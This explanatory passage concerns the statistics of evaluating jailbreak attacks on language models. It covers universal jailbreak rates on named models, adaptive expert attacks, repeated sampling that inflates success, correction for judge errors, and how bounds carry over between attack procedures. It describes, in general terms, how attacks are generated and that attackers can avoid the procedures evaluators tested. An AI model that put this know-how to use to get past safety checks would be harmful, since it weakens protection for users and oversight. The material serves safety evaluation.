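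An attack with a high success rate can therefore be uninformative, as can one that never works, like the fixed template run on GPT-5 Mini. Kaur recommends measuring $q_1$ on a model already known to be unsafe. FAR.AI's study had a rough equivalent in Grok 4.5, on which 6.3 per cent of random variants were universal jailbreaks. If Claude Fable 5 had been equally weak, the chance of all 1,000 variants failing would have been negligible. Their failure is therefore strong evidence that Claude resists these variants better than Grok does, but it does not show how Claude would do against other attacks.

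In an adaptive attack, the number of independent trials is much smaller than the number of prompts. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. To estimate how often such attempts succeed, evaluators would need many experts or teams to start from scratch without sharing results. If 20 teams all failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the next team's chance of success would be 14 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 teams, all of them failing.

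### When two success rates measure the same thing

Statistical precision doesn't help if two attack success rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing these rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its quantity. The researchers ask evaluators to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they mean and what the attacker is allowed to do.

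Researchers tested the effect of repeated attempts by sending 160 requests from a published jailbreak comparison to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They sent each request 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies vary widely. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison succeeded on 88 per cent, also with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from repetition.

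Errors by the judge can be corrected if evaluators know how common they are. Suppose the judge recognises a share $T$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $F$ of failures as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$A = T\alpha + F(1-\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{A-F}{T-F}.$$

With FAR.AI's overall figures, $T = 0.764$ and $F = 0.023$, a measured rate of 60 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 78 per cent. The correction has to use the judge's error rates for the model being tested. These rates were similar for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so judge error probably does not explain much of the difference between the two models.

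### When the attacker uses another procedure

All these estimates assume that someone keeps drawing attacks in the same way, and they may not apply well to someone who draws them differently. For biology on Grok 4.3, random search apparently found nothing and the upper limit is 0.3 per cent of random variants, yet 2 per cent of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks.

An estimate can carry over from one procedure to another if the two are similar enough. Suppose evaluators draw attack $x$ with probability $Q(x)$ and the attacker draws it with probability $P(x)$. If no attack is more than $M$ times as likely under the attacker's procedure, so that $P(x) \le M\,Q(x)$ for every $x$, then

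$$\text{attacker's success rate} \;\le\; M \times \text{evaluators' success rate}.$$

With $M = 10$, an upper limit of 0.3 per cent becomes 3 per cent. If the evaluators sample uniformly from $10^8$ variants and the attacker always uses the same one, $M$ is $10^8$ and the limit is useless because it exceeds 100 per cent. If the attacker uses a primitive that is not on the evaluators' list, $Q(x)$ is zero and no finite value of $M$ is large enough.

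Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks and deployment. All of a model's failures could occur on kinds of prompts that the benchmark almost never includes but users send constantly. Passing the benchmark, however many prompts it contained, would then put no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

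Even a uniform random sample of possible attacks can misrepresent what attackers do. FAR.AI's list has 21 primitives that strengthen an attack. If every combination of them were equally likely, the average attack would use ten or eleven, and fewer than one in 1,000 would use three or fewer. People who write jailbreaks by hand may well prefer those short combinations.

### Mixing procedures

Evaluators can reduce this problem by drawing attacks from several procedures that represent different kinds of attacker. One program might choose combinations uniformly, another might favour short ones, and others might use different language models to write attacks. Suppose the evaluators draw 200 attacks from each of five procedures and all 1,000 fail. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the five success rates add up to no more than about 1.5 per cent, so no single rate is higher than that.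 Drawing all 1,000 from one procedure would have given a tighter limit of about 0.3 per cent for that procedure, but no limit for the other four.

Evaluators could also use expert judgement without losing the benefits of random sampling. A program could pick primitives about as often as an expert does while leaving every combination some chance of selection. The evaluators could then estimate the success rate for uniform draws by weighting each result. A success that the program was 20 times as likely to pick as uniform sampling would count as one-twentieth. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few successes come from combinations the expert would hardly ever choose, because those receive very large weights.

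A mixed suite also lets evaluators check how well results carry over from some procedures to others. They could set an upper limit from four procedures, see whether the fifth exceeds it, and repeat this with each procedure in turn. FAR.AI's two pools already give one such result. On Grok 4.5, the random pool's rate was 6.3 per cent and the expert pool's was 77 per cent, so the first would have been a very poor prediction of the second.

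For a claim about an untried procedure, the sample size is the number of procedures tested, not the number of attacks. Suppose the attacker's procedure and the evaluators' five were drawn at random from the same population. Ignoring ties, there would be a one in six chance that the attacker's was the most successful. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the evaluators would have to test 19 procedures. Even then, the chance could still be above 5 per cent, because real attackers can find out which procedures a company has tested and choose a different one.
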